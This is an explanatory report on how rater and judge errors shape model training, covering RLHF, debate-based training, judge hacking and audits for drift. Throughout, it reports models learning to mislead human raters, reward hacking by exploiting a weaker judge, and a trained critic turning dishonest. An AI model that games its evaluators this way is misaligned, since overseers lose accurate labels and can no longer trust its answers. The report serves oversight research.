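Suppose a developer trains a model on questions like the one about the warfarin trial, where the right answer is one extra bleed for every 50 patients. At first, the model answers correctly 60% of the time. It makes a careless mistake, such as "one in two", 35% of the time, and a plausible mistake, such as "one in 25", 5% of the time. The rater accepts 80% of the right answers, 20% of the careless mistakes and 90% of the plausible ones. The rater accepts the plausible mistakes more often than the right answers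 because the rater would also have divided 100 by 4.

In each round, the developer keeps the accepted answers and trains the model to give answers in the same proportions. The last column shows the results for a rater who has the same error rates at the start but accepts both kinds of mistake equally often.

| Round | Right answers | Careless mistakes | Plausible mistakes | Answers accepted | Labels that are correct | Right answers with random errors |
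|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 35.0% | 5.0% | 59.5% | 76.5% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 88.7% | 0.8% | 10.5% | 80.6% | 72.6% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 78.7% | 0.0% | 21.3% | 82.1% | 65.1% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 25.9% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 87.4% | 28.2% | over 99.9% |

The first rounds help because they remove the careless mistakes. After that, the plausible mistake slowly replaces the right answer. The rater's habits don't change, but the share of correct labels falls from 76.5% to 28.2% because the model gives more of the answers that the rater gets wrong. The share of accepted answers keeps rising, so a developer who saw only the labels would think the model was still improving.

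The model ends up giving the plausible mistake here only because the rater accepts it more often than the truth. If the rater accepted the mistake 70% of the time, the model would eventually give mostly right answers.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when errors are random. If p is the share of wrong answers, it falls at the rate

η × J × p²(1 − p)² / σ

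where η sets the size of each training step and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. J is the share of right answers that the rater accepts minus the share of wrong ones. If J is above zero, right answers take over, however slowly. If it is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over.

J was 0.2 for the lenient rater in the first section and 0.725 for the strict one. By this formula, a model that is wrong half the time would learn about twice as fast from the strict rater, but it would eventually learn the same behavior from either one.

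*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that experiments broadly support this. In one, a model scored 72% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of its training questions, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. But another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Developers also have limited budgets, so slower learning usually means a less accurate model. False acceptances seem to do more damage than false rejections. At the same J of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections. It scored 20.8 when there were no errors.

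Systematic false acceptances can be much worse. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which researchers planted a flaw that made the rater accept certain wrong answers. The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. When the flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

### Training on human approval

Developers cannot ask people to rate every answer during training, so they usually train a second system, a *reward model*, to predict people's ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects the people who later check the answers.

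The team trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, it trained one reward model on people's ratings of similar answers and another on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Then 35 freelancers judged the answers, with the story text and three minutes for each. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

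| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | People's error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

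After the model's training, people approved more of its answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. Each story question had two options, so people's error rate of 58.5% was worse than random guessing. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they weren't rushing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers instead, the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

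Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the training code. The code cut the stories so short that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward models were never given the stories, so they could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check whether it was right.

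Chandna and colleagues retrained a model in one of the three settings, the stories with general preferences. They used a newer model and gave the full text to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. When they gave the newer model the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the study with people or retrain the programming model, although the code had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was part of the design, because people who rate answers often lack information too.

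Given the critique, the original figures are a poor guide to ordinary training. But the critique doesn't dispute that training on approval can reward misleading answers, and the results still show how badly people can judge a model's answers when it was trained on ratings from someone without the source. For factual claims, raters' ability to check sources therefore matters even more when their ratings train the model than when they only measure it. A rater who can't find the warfarin trial will mislabel some claims about it, and a model trained on those labels may learn to invent trials.

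### Training with a critic

Debate looked useful on fixed answers mainly because it reduced false acceptance, which could matter more in training, where false acceptances accumulate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an encouraging early result. An AI judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points as the debaters trained, but did not rise when consultants trained to persuade it. However, the debaters still had to defend answers assigned to them.

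In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its own answers. RLAIF is training on an AI judge's ratings, and *reward hacking* means raising those ratings by exploiting the judge's mistakes. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model attempted hard mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was correct. In the debate version, the model being trained also acted as a critic and earned a higher reward in that role when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed the same throughout. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results and to train one model for comparison.

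Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with correct labels. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's labels and training on correct ones. The published statistics overstate the certainty of the two-point gain, because the researchers counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without correct labels can't tell when accuracy has peaked. Without a critic, the judge got steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the model's accuracy fell while its rewards rose, much as in the worked example. With a critic, both the judge and the model stayed accurate for much longer. A method that stays near its peak is safer than one where training has to be stopped at the right moment.

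Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge's labels got worse sooner. Letting the model reply to the critic restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge.

The critic had to train alongside the model, since critics that did not learn gave no improvement. But training also made the critic less honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often did at first, but by the end it rarely agreed with any. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, because without a limit the critic soon won almost every debate.

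A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues shows why such limits matter. According to Kenton and colleagues, the critic in that study learned to win with unfounded objections, yet the other debater's answers still became more accurate. The formula for J can explain this, because a judge that accepts only 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones gives poor labels but still rewards right answers more often. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems in the Wells study were too easy, leaving the model little to learn about solving or criticising them.

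Both studies used mathematics, where a judge can check an objection more easily than in medicine. Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped weak judges rate fixed answers, but did not test whether critics still help when the ratings train the model.

### Does the judge's accuracy or its lead over the model matter more?

A weaker judge might fail sooner because it makes more mistakes, or because the model is so far ahead of it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations by training two small models on school mathematics with different judges. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the judge was at least as large as the model.

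The table shows five pairings with the smaller model. The first column of figures is the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Wang set each judge to accept 80% of right answers at the start.

| Judge | Judge's score at the start | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 44.9% | 99% |
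| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 26.5% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16.1% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28.2% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 26.8% | 89% |

Across the 12 pairings, judges that scored better at the start generally accepted fewer wrong answers later (a rank correlation of −0.69). The correlation with the judge's lead over the model was weaker, at −0.30, and could be due to chance. In one comparison that Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead reached the threshold for being fooled 3.5 times sooner. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the effects of starting score and lead statistically. The study also provides little evidence about judges much weaker than the model, the case that concerns researchers most.

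None of the judges improved either model's accuracy by more than four points on average. Training the larger model on correct labels raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges' labels caused its lack of progress. The smaller model did not clearly improve even with correct labels.

For a developer choosing a rater, the most useful result may be that the judges' starting results were a poor guide to their later ones. Three of the judges accepted between 26% and 29% of wrong answers at the start, and between 76% and 89% later. Even the best judge went from accepting about one wrong answer in six to nearly one in two.

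### How much systematic error can oversight tolerate?

In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI argues that a debate procedure should be safe even if people are sometimes systematically wrong. He assumes that people err on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. The procedure lets the critic overrule the human answer on up to that fraction of questions. With ideal debaters, a claim wins only if the argument for it holds no matter which answers the critic overrules.

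It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring how often people are wrong. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters may learn to rely on unusual questions, most of which people get wrong. The worked example shows the same effect, with the plausible mistake growing from 5% of answers to 74%.

It is also unclear how large ε should be. Irving suggests raising it until the procedure stops being useful and then lowering it a little, which he admits is not ideal. A reader objected that the critic could use its whole allowance on the few answers that matter to one question, making even a true claim impossible to defend.

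Replacing a single judge with a varied jury might reduce ε, but not on claims that most jurors get wrong. Even if such claims are rare, training will favour those mistakes, so a jury that looks accurate on ordinary claims could still be a poor source of training labels.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, give reasons to expect such shared mistakes. They discuss AI systems that do safety research, but their argument also applies to factual claims. Human reviewers share biases, and training on their approval leaves the errors they are least likely to catch. The researchers predict that choosing judges more carefully or organising their discussions better will probably not be enough, but none of the training experiments above used a varied jury. In the AI panels that were measured, nine models were worth about two independent votes, which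 suggests that variety is hard to obtain by adding models.

### Which mistakes would each arrangement teach?

None of these training experiments compared the arrangements on factual claims. The table therefore extrapolates from the mistakes that raters made on fixed answers.

| Source of the labels | False claims that training would probably encourage |
|---|---|
| Lay raters with search | Claims that misapply a reliable page, or that several unreliable sites repeat |
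| Experts working alone | Errors that take a long time to find |
| Experts settling disputes with an AI rater | Errors that both overlook, so that nobody raises a dispute |
| AI rater | False claims that it accepts confidently, many of which would also fool other AI raters |
| Confidence routing | The AI rater's confident mistakes, which no person sees |
| Judge who hears a debate or critique | Claims whose flaw the critic misses or the judge can't follow |
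| Varied panel | Mistakes that most members share |

Systematic false rejections can also train the model to omit true claims. If lay raters usually reject the true statement that ibuprofen can cause bleeding without changing the INR, the model will learn to leave it out, and users will lose a useful warning even if every remaining sentence is accurate. A critic that objects to everything could have the same effect on true claims that are hard to defend briefly.

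### Can fresh audits detect the drift?

Retesting the rater on the original gold labels would not reveal the problem. In the worked example, the rater would still label 76.5% of the original answers correctly after 30 rounds. Planted errors have the same limitation if people wrote them before training began. Gupta and Joshi warn that tests on fixed answers may underestimate false acceptance during training, and Wang's results show how large the difference can be.

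An audit has to use new answers from the model as it trains. In the worked example, 12% of accepted answers are wrong after three rounds and 23% after ten. If experts checked 200 accepted answers at each point and made no mistakes, they would find about 24 errors the first time and 47 the second. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the developer would have good reason to return to the earlier version of the model.

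The experts don't have to catch every error to see signs of a rise. If they consistently noticed half, they would find about 12 and then 23. But if they made the same mistake as the rater, they would find almost nothing at either point. Wen and colleagues similarly warn that a model that has learned to mislead raters may also mislead developers who check a few answers themselves.

Auditors therefore need something that the training rater lacks, such as the full trial report, a calculation done from scratch or several hours to check one claim. They should also label the claims before seeing the rater's verdict. Unlike Audit-then-Score, the audit has to include claims that nobody disputes.

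The developer also has to keep the audit separate from training. If the experts' labels become part of the reward, the model will learn the experts' systematic errors too, and those experts can no longer provide an independent check. Repeatedly choosing whichever version of the model scores best in the audit has a weaker form of the same effect. A second group of experts, whose labels never influence training or the choice of model, could check for this if they don't share the first group's systematic errors.
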